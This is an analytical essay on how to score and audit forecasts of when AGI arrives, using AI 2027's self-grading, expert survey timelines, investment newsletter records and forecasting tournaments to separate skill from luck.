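Even a careful definition of AGI will leave room for argument, so the auditor can name a panel in advance and score the forecast against the panel's majority view. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its surveys, asking when more than half of its own panelists will agree that AGI exists, under a written definition. However, the answer then depends partly on how stubborn the panelists are, and many of them have public timelines to defend.

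If everyone agrees that AGI has arrived but they disagree about when, the auditor can score the probability each forecaster gave to the whole disputed period. Suppose that period is 2027 to 2029. Ada gave those years 82% − 50% = 32% and scores ln 0.32 = −1.14. Ben gave them 15% and scores −1.90.

A dispute about whether AGI has arrived at all is harder to work around. At the end of 2028, Ada would be ahead by 0.69 if AGI had arrived that year and behind by 1.16 if it hadn't. The auditor should publish both results and leave the ranking open, because averaging them would hide that the ranking depends entirely on whether AGI had arrived.

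### Forecasters who change their minds

Forecasters should update, but an audit that scores only their latest forecast rewards them for waiting until the answer is obvious. Metaculus solves this by weighting each forecast by how long it stood. If someone forecasts when a three-month question opens and revises after one month, the original counts for one third of the score and the revision for two thirds.

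A forecaster might say in January 2024 that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, cut this to 10% in January 2026, and cut it to 1% that December. If AGI doesn't arrive by the deadline, the final forecast alone would get a log score of −0.01. Weighting each forecast's log score by how long it stood (24 months, 11 months and one month) gives −0.49, which describes what readers heard over the three years much better. The auditor should compare two forecasters only over months when both had a forecast standing, since whoever joins late has an easier task.

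The table uses AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's median forecasts as an example. It follows the project in treating a bare year as the middle of that year, and it assumes for illustration that AGI arrives in mid-2029.

| Forecast made | Median for AGI | Months it stood | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2030 | 9 | 1.0 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 16 | 0 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 26 | 2.0 |
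| February 2025 | 2028 | 6 | 1.0 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 3 | 0.5 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2 | 1.0 |

An admirer could quote the 2021 forecast and call him exactly right, while a critic could quote the December 2022 forecast, which stood the longest, and call him two years early. The time-weighted error is about 1.1 years. As of December 2026, none of these medians has come due, so nobody can mark them wrong yet.

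Forecasters sometimes change the question they are answering as well as their answer. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project said its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its forecasters had been unclear about this before, and some had already been making that assumption. The new forecasts may be more useful, but they are conditional, so they can't be scored if governments do slow AI down, and they don't replace the older ones.

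### Grading AI 2027 before 2027

Survival scores give an auditor little information in the first few years, so the auditor may want to check whether the steps leading up to the event are on time. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually well suited to this check because it gave numbers for many of the steps. In its scenario, AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027.

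Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity they estimated a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had a leading company reach $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months, until October, so its pace was about a third.

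Other results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%, averaging over categories of prediction. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power and they didn't want one topic to dominate. That reason is sensible, and the choice lowered their own grade. It would be more credible if they had chosen the method before publishing the scenario.

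They judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace too, but some of those needed little foresight. One passage describes companies training models to follow a written specification, which they were already doing in April 2025, and the graders concede that "this was an easy one". They also record a miss on the leading company's lead over its rivals, which was three to nine months in the scenario but at most about two months in reality.

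Progress on METR's time horizon was either 1.04 or 0.66 times as fast as predicted, depending on which prediction is used, so the forecast was either on time or about 50% too fast. The 1.04 figure compares progress with a typical run of the authors' forecasting model in which AI automates coding in March 2027. The 0.66 figure compares it with the curve on a graph they had shared with the public, which contained an error and rose too steeply.

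An auditor should score the graph, because that is what people saw, and list the model's figure separately. The choice matters because AI Futures Project uses pace to adjust its dates:

adjusted date = April 2025 + (time from April 2025 to the predicted date) / pace

The scenario has coding automated at the start of 2027. At 1.04 times the scenario's pace, that would happen in December 2026, and at 0.66 times, in November 2027. A mistake in drawing one curve therefore shifts the date by almost a year. At the overall pace of 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

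The later update in 2026 put the pace at 70% to 90%, and a pace of 75% would mean coding automation in mid-2027. This range isn't directly comparable with February's 65%, because the authors had meanwhile dropped some old predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among their worst misses. Dropping old benchmarks makes some sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but an audit of the scenario has to include them.

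The update also reported new errors. It described the scenario's early 2026 section, on coding automation, as very accurate, but the mid-2026 section had China merging its AI projects into one, which apparently hadn't happened. The biggest numerical miss was on how much the public would care about AI. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author suggested that they should perhaps have left public attention out, because it doesn't affect how fast AI advances. That's correct, but leaving it out would also have raised the pace, and the argument would have been more convincing if made before they knew the result.

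### Whether early milestones are evidence about the end date

A milestone is evidence for a short timeline only to the extent that it was more likely if the short timeline is correct:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the milestone if the timeline is short / chance if it is long)

Suppose someone starts at even odds between coding automation by the end of 2027 and a much later date. If OpenAI's revenue had an 80% chance of reaching $18 billion under the short timeline and 60% under the long one, reaching it raises the probability of the short timeline only from 50% to 57%. If the benchmark score of 85% had a 50% chance under the short timeline and 20% under the long one, missing it lowers that probability from 50% to 38%. These chances are invented, but anyone who treats a milestone as confirmation needs estimates like them, because a milestone that is equally likely under both timelines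 isn't evidence for either.

Looking at the same milestones hasn't resolved much of the disagreement between forecasters. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were 11 years apart in January 2024, three years apart in April 2025 and about four years apart in January 2026. A commenter on the later update pointed out that they still weren't converging, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The earlier convergence wasn't all due to milestones either, since Lifland attributes part of one change to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

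The evidence has also pointed in different directions within a few months. Both forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records the same reversal.

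Some milestones are beyond what current tests can reliably measure. In a typical run of the scenario's model, AI completes tasks of about three working weeks with 80% success by the end of 2026. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

AI Futures Project now relies more on "uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In its simplest model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the doubling time is five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But the present uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too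 low because of who took part, and Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in a survey. Reaching 20 would take 33 months from an uplift of 1.2 and 13 months from an uplift of 4.

Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. This agreement is some evidence for those dates, but weaker than three independent estimates would be, because the same few people guessed the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

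A direct test would compare forecasters' accuracy on early milestones with their accuracy on the final date, which nobody can do until that date is known. For now, the nearest substitute is accuracy on short-term questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve within six to 24 months and using it to weight longer forecasts. It cites an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks by more than any other group. That is a weak reason to distrust their long timelines from those years, because a person can be wrong about mathematics benchmarks and right about how long it takes to get from there to AGI. An auditor should publish interim results in a separate table and leave them out of the timeline score.

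### Experts' and superforecasters' timelines

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 gives much later dates than AI Futures Project does. The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

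The headline date of 2050 is easy to misread as even odds of AGI by 2050. To get F(t), the auditor has to multiply by the 80%:

- by 2039, 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The curve reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The curve is a rough reconstruction, because the median answers to separate questions may not match any one person's view when combined.

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was December 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is arguably a higher bar than the institute's, which would make the disagreement even larger than the gap between the dates. Survival scores should begin to separate the two views fairly soon. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, Kokotajlo's January forecast will score −0.69, while the experts' curve, which gives AGI a less than 20% chance of arriving by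 then, will score above −0.22.

The institute's panel has already had one near-term surprise. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and all the panel's groups expected it to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while people were still answering, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the panel expected by December had happened within three weeks. By the reasoning above, this should shift the panelists' AGI dates only if they think such a jump is much more likely if AGI is near.

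Superforecasters' views have changed a lot over a longer period. In the institute's 2022 tournament, described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, their median chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists was 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. The 2026 panel's answers imply about 40% by 2047, though the questions differ and the forecasters may too. An audit should keep the 2022 forecast open whatever superforecasters say now. The 1% forecast will score −0.01 if Bostrom doesn't affirm AGI by 2030 and −4.6 if he does.

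## Telling skill from luck: do good records persist?

Someone will have the best score in any audit, even if every forecaster is guessing. To find out whether good scores reflect skill, an auditor can test for persistence, the degree to which a forecaster's past results predict their later ones. Unlike luck, skill should carry over from one period to the next. Economists who tested investment newsletters in the 1990s found little persistence that a subscriber could have used, but psychologists who tested forecasters of world politics found a great deal.

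### Newsletters after good and bad years

After adjusting for volatility, Graham and Harvey found that more than three quarters of the letters trailed the market over their whole records. The exact share is a little uncertain. In their 1994 draft, fewer than 25% of letters beat a matched portfolio, but LeCompte, in *Classic Papers*, summarises a 1995 version in which the figure is fewer than 35%.

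Graham and Harvey also made the comparison year by year. The table gives a letter's chance of beating the market after a run of winning or losing years.

| Length of run | Chance of winning next year after a winning run | After a losing run |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 37.3% | 32.4% |
| Two years | 47.6% | 33.5% |
| Three years | 45.2% | 28.9% |
| Four years | 54.5% | 23.8% |

Newsletters that beat the market one year were only five percentage points more likely to beat it the next year than newsletters that had trailed it. A subscriber who picked one of the previous year's winners would still have trailed the market nearly two times in three.

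The gap is much wider after longer runs, but the sample contains only 30 cases of three winning years in a row, compared with 168 of three losing years. Graham and Harvey concluded that poor performance drove the persistence. The imbalance in these counts is weak evidence for that, because most years were losing years. Letters won about 34% of the time, judging by the one-year figures. If each year's result had been independent of the others, with that same chance of winning, losing runs of three would have been about seven times as common as winning runs, but they were 5.6 times as common.

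After two wins in a row, newsletters won again 47.6% of the time, well above 34%. But this comes from only about 60 cases, which weren't independent because one publisher could have several portfolios in the data that won or lost together.

Graham and Harvey also compared four-year periods. A letter that did one point better than another in the first period tended to do 0.83 points better in the second, and the figure for the next pair of periods was 0.62. Most of this apparently strong persistence was in poor performance, since only three of 46 letters beat the market in two consecutive periods. Some of it may also have arisen because the comparison included only letters that survived both periods. Risky letters that do badly tend to close, so the risky letters that remain are the ones that did well twice.

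Jaffe and Mahoney studied stock picks instead of market timing. They found that letters with high raw returns were modestly more likely to have high returns later, but this persistence vanished when they compared the picks with similar stocks. According to CXO Advisory's *Classic Paper*, a summary of the study, these were stocks with a similar size, share price and ratio of accounting value to market value. The persistence may therefore have come from investing style. If an editor always recommends small, fast-growing companies, and such companies do well for six years, his record will look good too. His subscribers could have got much the same result from a fund that bought that kind of stock.

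According to the summary, the newsletters' portfolios returned an average of 1.32% a month before trading costs from 1980 to 1996, while the S&P 500 returned 1.26%. Trading costs would probably have wiped out that advantage of about 0.7 percentage points a year.

Among the 153 letters Metrick studied over 17 years, no more had superior records than chance would produce, and the best record wasn't unusually good for a sample of that size. Following past winners earned no more than comparable investments did. An earlier draft, *The Equity Performance of Investment Newsletters* (1997), found some short-term persistence among 145 letters, but not enough for a statistically significant profit. The version Metrick published in 1999 reported no evidence of short-run "hot hands".

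### Evidence that some advisers had skill

Graham and Harvey's later study, *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters* (1997), was more positive about newsletters. It examined 326 timing strategies from 1983 to 1995 and found that, as a group, they showed no special knowledge of the market's direction. But letters whose previous recommendations had got the direction right "may provide valuable information about future returns". This is consistent with the rise from 37.3% to 47.6% in the earlier data, although the two samples overlap by about ten years, so neither independently confirms the other.

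*The performance of professional market timers* (Chance and Hemler, 2001) found significant timing ability among 30 professionals whose recommendations determined trades in customers' accounts between 1986 and 1994. This result and the newsletter results could both be right. Advisers who manage clients' money may be better than the average newsletter editor, and the study also used daily data, which can reveal timing ability that monthly data miss.

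Hulbert's own figures show that subscribers who chose newsletters by their past records would have done better in an index fund. CBS News' *Don't be misled by financial newsletters* reports how the top 10% of newsletters performed after he had selected them by past record. Those with the best previous three years returned 9.6% a year between 1984 and 2010, while the S&P 500 returned 12.0%. Those with the best previous five years returned 8.9% between 1986 and 2010, against 11.5%. The top newsletters may still have been slightly better than average, since they trailed the index by about 2.5 points a year, while newsletters as a whole trailed by 3.7 points from 1981 to 2010.

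Following the single best letter could be disastrous. MarketWatch's *These numbers show why you shouldn’t follow the latest hot stock picker* gives Hulbert's calculation for an investor who switched every January 1 to the letter with the best record:

| Record used to choose the letter | Return per year since 1991 |
|---|---|
| Previous year | −16.7% |
| Previous five years | 4.3% |
| Previous ten years | 9.3% |

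At −16.7% a year, $1,000 would have shrunk to about $5 by the end of 2019. Hulbert attributes this to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because it would only bring the winners back to the average, and the average newsletter made money. The newsletter that tops a one-year ranking of hundreds is probably also one of the riskiest, so a large loss can follow its large gain. A portfolio that triples and then falls by 90% ends up 70% below its starting value.

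### How many predictions a test needs

Weak evidence of skill isn't the same as evidence of no skill. An unskilled forecaster passes a statistical test at the 5% level only 5% of the time. The test's power is the chance that a skilled forecaster passes. Suppose an auditor wants 80% power to tell a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time. The auditor needs about 194 independent calls:

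n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time would need about 780 calls to have an 80% chance of passing the test. With 25 calls, even one who is right 60% of the time would pass only about 15% of the time.

Seven of the 68 commentators in CXO Advisory's older grading had at least 194 forecasts, and the most accurate of the seven was right 53% of the time. The other 61 had fewer forecasts, so a hit rate near 50% is weak evidence for or against their having any skill.

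Counting hits is an inefficient way to compare people who give probabilities. Brier scores use more of the information, but they also need large samples. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a contest between someone who knows the true probabilities and someone who is always off by ten percentage points. On questions with a true chance near 50%, the error worsens the second person's average Brier score by only 0.01, while luck typically moves the score on one question by about 0.1. The second person still has a 16% chance of finishing ahead after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400.

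Nobody knows the true probabilities, so MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two real forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by d, the gap between their average scores over N questions has a standard deviation from luck of at most d/√N. For a typical difference of ten percentage points and 64 questions, that is 0.1/8 = 0.0125, so an auditor should look for a gap of more than about 0.025, or two standard deviations, before concluding that the forecasters really differ. The average scores of Metaculus's two sets of forecasts differed by 0.025 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, so even that comparison is borderline if the forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points.

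### The best of many forecasters

Testing many people makes lucky records almost inevitable. If 68 forecasters have no skill and each makes 100 independent calls, the best will be right about 62% of the time on average, and the worst about 38%. There is a 97% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% level.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of people tested. With 68 people and 100 calls each, someone would need about 68 correct calls to pass. David Nassar came first in CXO Advisory's older grading with 68.2%, but on only 44 forecasts, so he would fail the corrected test. Ken Fisher, who was right on 66.4% of 120 forecasts, would be the only commentator with a record too good to attribute to coin-flipping, while five would have records too bad to attribute to it. However, the test assumes independent forecasts, and many of them overlapped. If the overlap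 halved the evidence, Fisher would fail too. A coin flip is also the wrong baseline for commentators with a strong stance.

The winner of a contest might not be one of its more skilled forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions and 300 people, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate people never won. They gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Less accurate people gave more varied answers, and a few of them erred, by luck, toward the actual outcomes.

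If every event has a true chance of 50%, a perfect forecaster answers 50% every time and gets a total squared error of exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who answers 40% or 60% at random will do worse on average, with a total of 26, but has about a 15% chance of getting below 25. In a contest with a hundred such people, several will probably beat the perfect forecaster.

This paradox depends on some contestants being nearly perfect. When Aldous raised the errors to between 15 and 45 points, the better forecasters were more likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect. AI forecasters are probably closer to this case. Aldous also assumed that people's errors were independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

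Skill is harder to tell from luck when a contest has few questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that if 200 people answer ten questions, the top three may owe their places as much to luck as to skill, and recommends basing rewards on much larger sets of questions.

### When one surprise settles many predictions

Predictions about AI often come true or fail together. A new model that is unexpectedly good at reasoning can beat forecasts on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks in the same week, and then on revenue a few months later. Someone who predicted fast progress on all of these will be right many times because of one event.

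If the average correlation between a forecaster's calls is r, a standard formula gives the number of independent calls that would provide as much evidence:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Forty calls with a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information as 4.5 independent ones (40 / 8.8). Adding more calls of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is five here.

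Suppose a commentator gets 30 of 40 AI predictions right. Someone with a 50% chance of being right on each prediction would do that well only about once in 900 attempts if the predictions were independent, but roughly once in seven if the correlation between them were 0.2. The record therefore doesn't show that the commentator is very good, though they may be.

An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing questions that depend on different events. One question each on coding benchmarks, chip exports, court rulings and robot sales provides more evidence than four on coding benchmarks. The auditor can also sort the questions into related groups and count each group as one event when calculating the margin of error. This is crude, because a large breakthrough can affect several groups at once, but it is much better than counting every question separately.

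### Pulling a record towards the group

A forecaster who gets 18 of 25 calls right has a hit rate of 72%, which would just pass a significance test at the 5% level if no other forecasters were tested. But 72% probably overestimates how often this person will be right in future, since few forecasters are that accurate over the long run. Shrinkage moves the estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when there is less evidence.

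One way to do this is to start everyone with the same imaginary record. A prior called Beta(50,50) works like 100 earlier calls of which 50 were right. Adding the real calls gives

(18 + 50) / (25 + 100) = 54%

and a 95% interval of about 46% to 63%. If the same person had got 180 of 250 right, the estimate would be 66%, because the real record would outweigh the imaginary one.

The right strength for the prior depends on how much forecasters' true accuracy varies, which the auditor can estimate from the spread of their scores. The 68 hit rates in CXO Advisory's older grading have a standard deviation of about ten points. If the forecasts were independent, luck alone would produce nearly seven points, leaving about seven for real differences (because variances add, not standard deviations). If overlap between forecasts halved the evidence, luck would produce more than nine points, leaving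 only about three. A Beta(50,50) prior has a standard deviation of five points, which is between these two estimates. Some of the real differences would come from stance, so the spread in skill may be smaller still.

Metrick argues for this kind of reasoning, called Bayesian, because ordinary tests so often fail to detect skill. He, Klaas Baks and Jessica Wachter considered an investor choosing between index funds and actively managed mutual funds. The investor starts with a belief about how common skilled managers are, uses past returns to update the belief about each manager, and then decides where to invest. "Skill" here means something like expected returns three percentage points a year above comparable investments. The three researchers found that investors should put some money into active funds if they believe at least one manager in 10,000 has skill.

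No ordinary test could tell whether one manager in 10,000 has skill or none do. Metrick concludes that the case against active funds can't rest on returns alone. His result shows that failing to find significant skill is a poor reason to ignore every good record, though it doesn't show that skilled managers exist.

The same reasoning applies to the lucky winner among 68 commentators. A record of 62 right out of 100 is about 17 times as likely from someone whose true rate is 60% as from someone whose true rate is 50%. If one forecaster in ten is skilled in this sense, the record raises the chance that this one is skilled from 10% to 65%. If one in 1,000 is skilled, it raises the chance from 0.1% to less than 2%. Readers can reasonably disagree about how common skill is, so an auditor should publish the result for several priors, including one based on the group's own scores.

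### Eight commentators graded twice

CXO Advisory graded eight people in both its older project and its newer one. The last column shows the difference between each person's recent accuracy and the accuracy their stance alone would have produced.

| Commentator | Right, older grading | Right since 2022 | Bullish share since 2022 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis Navellier | 60% | 46% | 90% | −12 |
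| Bob Doll | 55% | 41% | 41% | +2 |
| Gary Kaltbaum | 53% | 42% | 49% | 0 |
| Marc Faber | 45% | 29% | 14% | 0 |
| Jeremy Grantham | 44% | 19% | 0% | −4 |
| Linda Schurman | 41% | 50% | 36% | +13 |
| Steven Jon Kaplan | 32% | 14% | 2% | −10 |
| Steve Saville | 24% | 25% | 13% | −3 |

The rank correlation between the two gradings is about 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order both times and 0 no relationship. This moderate correlation could be due to luck, which with only eight people produces one at least that far from zero about one time in five. The usual threshold for significance with a group this small is 0.74.

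A lasting stance, bullish or bearish, seems a better explanation than lasting skill. The older hit rates have a rank correlation of 0.76 with how bullish people have been since 2022, compared with 0.52 for recent accuracy. Their correlation with the gaps, which adjust for recent stance, is almost zero. Navellier had the best older record and has the worst gap. None of this is firm with only eight people, and it would be better to adjust the older grades for stance too. But anyone who cites the 0.52 as evidence of skill would have to explain why the correlation disappears after the adjustment.

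### Where skill does persist

The best evidence for lasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes how participants gave probabilities for the same world events, from a few weeks to several months ahead.

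*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71 between people's accuracy in one season and the next, for three pairs of seasons. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), of Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting*, gives a similar year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and reports that about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second. Newsletter results also persisted strongly from one four-year period to the next, but hardly any newsletters beat the market in both.

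A correlation of 0.70 means an auditor should expect someone's lead over the average to shrink by about 30% the next season. For the forecaster with 18 of 25 calls right, the Beta(50,50) prior shrank the lead by 80%.

Luck alone can't explain the tournament results, because accuracy was related to scores on psychological tests that volunteers took before each year's forecasting. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that people who were better at inductive and numerical reasoning, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics made more accurate forecasts. Training also improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year.

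But the correlation may overstate how much individual judgment persists, for several reasons:

- Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered. Someone who was slightly above average and answered nearly everything could therefore get a high score every season, partly because of a lasting habit of taking part.
- Accuracy went along with effort. People who forecast more often and made smaller revisions did better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.57.
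- The organisers put top performers together in elite teams, as Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, explain. Superforecasters then kept their accuracy for two years running, but some of the credit may belong to their teammates.

Past accuracy was also a poor guide to any single forecast, with an average correlation of 0.13. A track record therefore helps a reader much less in judging one prediction than in judging how well a forecaster will do over many questions. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* found minimal correlation between performance in the two rounds of a small COVID-19 tournament among English public health practitioners, though only nine people took part in both.

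The difference between tournaments and newsletters probably comes largely from what people were forecasting. Stock prices already include most public information, but no price does the same for most questions about world politics. The tournament also had hundreds of questions on varied subjects, while newsletter editors mostly made one kind of forecast about one market. Tournament scores compared each person with others on the same question, so a surprise that made a question hard for everyone had less effect on the ranking.

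Knowledgeable AI forecasters, like those in the tournament, can have information that a simple baseline leaves out. But public AI predictions, like newsletters, have few independent outcomes and come from people with strong stances. Some AI forecasters are probably more skilled than others, but identifying them would take much longer than in a tournament with more than 100 questions a season. Asking every forecaster the same questions would help more than any statistical correction.

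Forecasters' written reasoning might provide some evidence of skill before they have a track record. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model score explanations for 60 features, such as the use of base rates or overconfident simplification. A combined score had a correlation of 0.55 with people's accuracy over a season. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than at identifying the best ones. Human raters judged the same kind of material partly by its length, which had almost no relation to accuracy. All the forecasting questions were about geopolitics, so an auditor would need to test the method on AI predictions before using it. Forecasters who knew about the method might also start writing to raise their scores.

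### What an AI score can claim

An auditor can usually say more about a group than about an individual, as CXO Advisory notes about its own results. If the 6,582 forecasts it graded were independent, the margin of error on their overall accuracy of 46.9% would be about 1.2 percentage points either way. Even if overlap reduced them to the equivalent of a tenth as many independent forecasts, the margin would be under four points. For one person with 40 independent forecasts, it is about 15 points.

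However, a large group doesn't average out a surprise that affects everyone in it. Suppose 50 forecasters predict fast AI progress, 50 predict slow progress, and one breakthrough makes most of the first 50 right. The difference between the groups will be huge, and statistically significant by ordinary formulas, but it reflects only one event. An auditor should wait for results from several years and several areas of AI before saying that optimists or sceptics forecast better.

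An individual forecaster's standing is better reported as an interval than as a single rank. MacKay's mathematics department at York ran a prediction contest for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He won it by 0.002 and concluded that he had probably got lucky. He estimates that the top 15 to 20 people in such a contest could be ranked confidently only to within about three to five places either way. Numbering AI forecasters from 1 to 50 would imply far more precision than that.

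The auditor could instead publish a shrunken estimate with its interval, such as "54%, probably between 46% and 63%" for the person with 18 of 25 right. The commentator with 30 of 40 right would get only 51% under the same prior, because those 40 calls are correlated and count as about 4.5 independent ones. Where most of the intervals overlap, the auditor should list people alphabetically.

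## Why audiences reward boldness and what a score can do

People tend to listen to a forecaster they remember for predicting a crash, and few check that person's average over all predictions. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that choosing forecasters this way can be worse than useless, because correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment.

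### How a correct call can be a bad sign

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that because extreme outcomes are rare, someone who takes all the available information into account will seldom predict one. Someone who overreacts to signals will predict them often, and will therefore be right about more of them.

Suppose surprises in inflation follow a bell curve, and two economists read the same business survey, in which half the variation is information about inflation and half is noise. The careful economist halves the survey's figure to allow for the noise, while the credulous one uses it unchanged. A forecast counts as extreme if it is as high as the top 5% of outcomes. Over 1,000 forecasts, about 50 outcomes will be that high.

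| Economist | Extreme calls | Correct extreme calls | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Credulous | 122 | 32 | 1.0 |

The credulous economist correctly predicts five times as many of the extreme outcomes and has twice the error. If the two types are equally common, someone who has just made an extreme call has an 84% chance of being credulous if the call was correct and a 96% chance if it was wrong. Being right counts in a forecaster's favour, but not by enough to offset the evidence of credulity from making an extreme call.

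Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation. Denrell summarises the results in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), an interview with the Harvard Business Review. In the experiments, the people who made wild bets that paid off were on average the worst predictors. In the survey, the economist who correctly called the most unusual outcomes (six) had the worst overall record. That economist's forecasts missed by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others.

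Another of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to predict a bout of high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55, according to Warwick Business School, where Denrell taught.

The survey evidence is limited. In an unsigned post on the trading blog Daily Speculations, a critic complains that the data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. All the economists were forecasting the same few periods, so one or two surprises could have produced most of the correct extreme forecasts. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who correctly predicted more of these outcomes also had larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53. The critic argues that this correlation comes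 partly from how the measure is defined, because people who make many extreme forecasts are bound to have large errors.

That is true, but it is close to what Denrell and Fang were trying to show. The correlation suggests that extreme forecasting reduced accuracy overall in those three years. It might have appeared more accurate in a period that included the 2008 crash, so the model is more convincing than the data.

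### Forgetting what didn't happen

Suppose 100 events each have a 5% chance of happening, and five of them happen. A forecaster who gives 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0475. Another who gives 40% every time gets 0.17, more than three times as bad. But on the five events that happened, the 40% forecaster scores 0.36 and the 5% forecaster scores 0.90. A journalist who looks back at those five can truthfully write that one forecaster gave them eight times the probability the other did. The 95 false alarms rarely come up, because few people write about events that didn't happen.

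The 5% forecaster may also get blamed for the five surprises, even though they made no mistake. Denrell makes this point about people who expected Elvis and the Beatles to fail. Their predictions look foolish now but were probably sensible given what anyone knew at the time.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes to show how badly this kind of hindsight can mislead. They compared a forecaster who makes the best use of the available information, one who has no information and always predicts the average, and an "extremist" who has the best information but deliberately raises every forecast by 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

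| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of information | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| No information | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Someone who judged only by the most extreme outcomes would pick the forecaster who was wrong on purpose. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping predictions by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. An auditor who collects all of that forecaster's 40% forecasts will find that only 5% came true.

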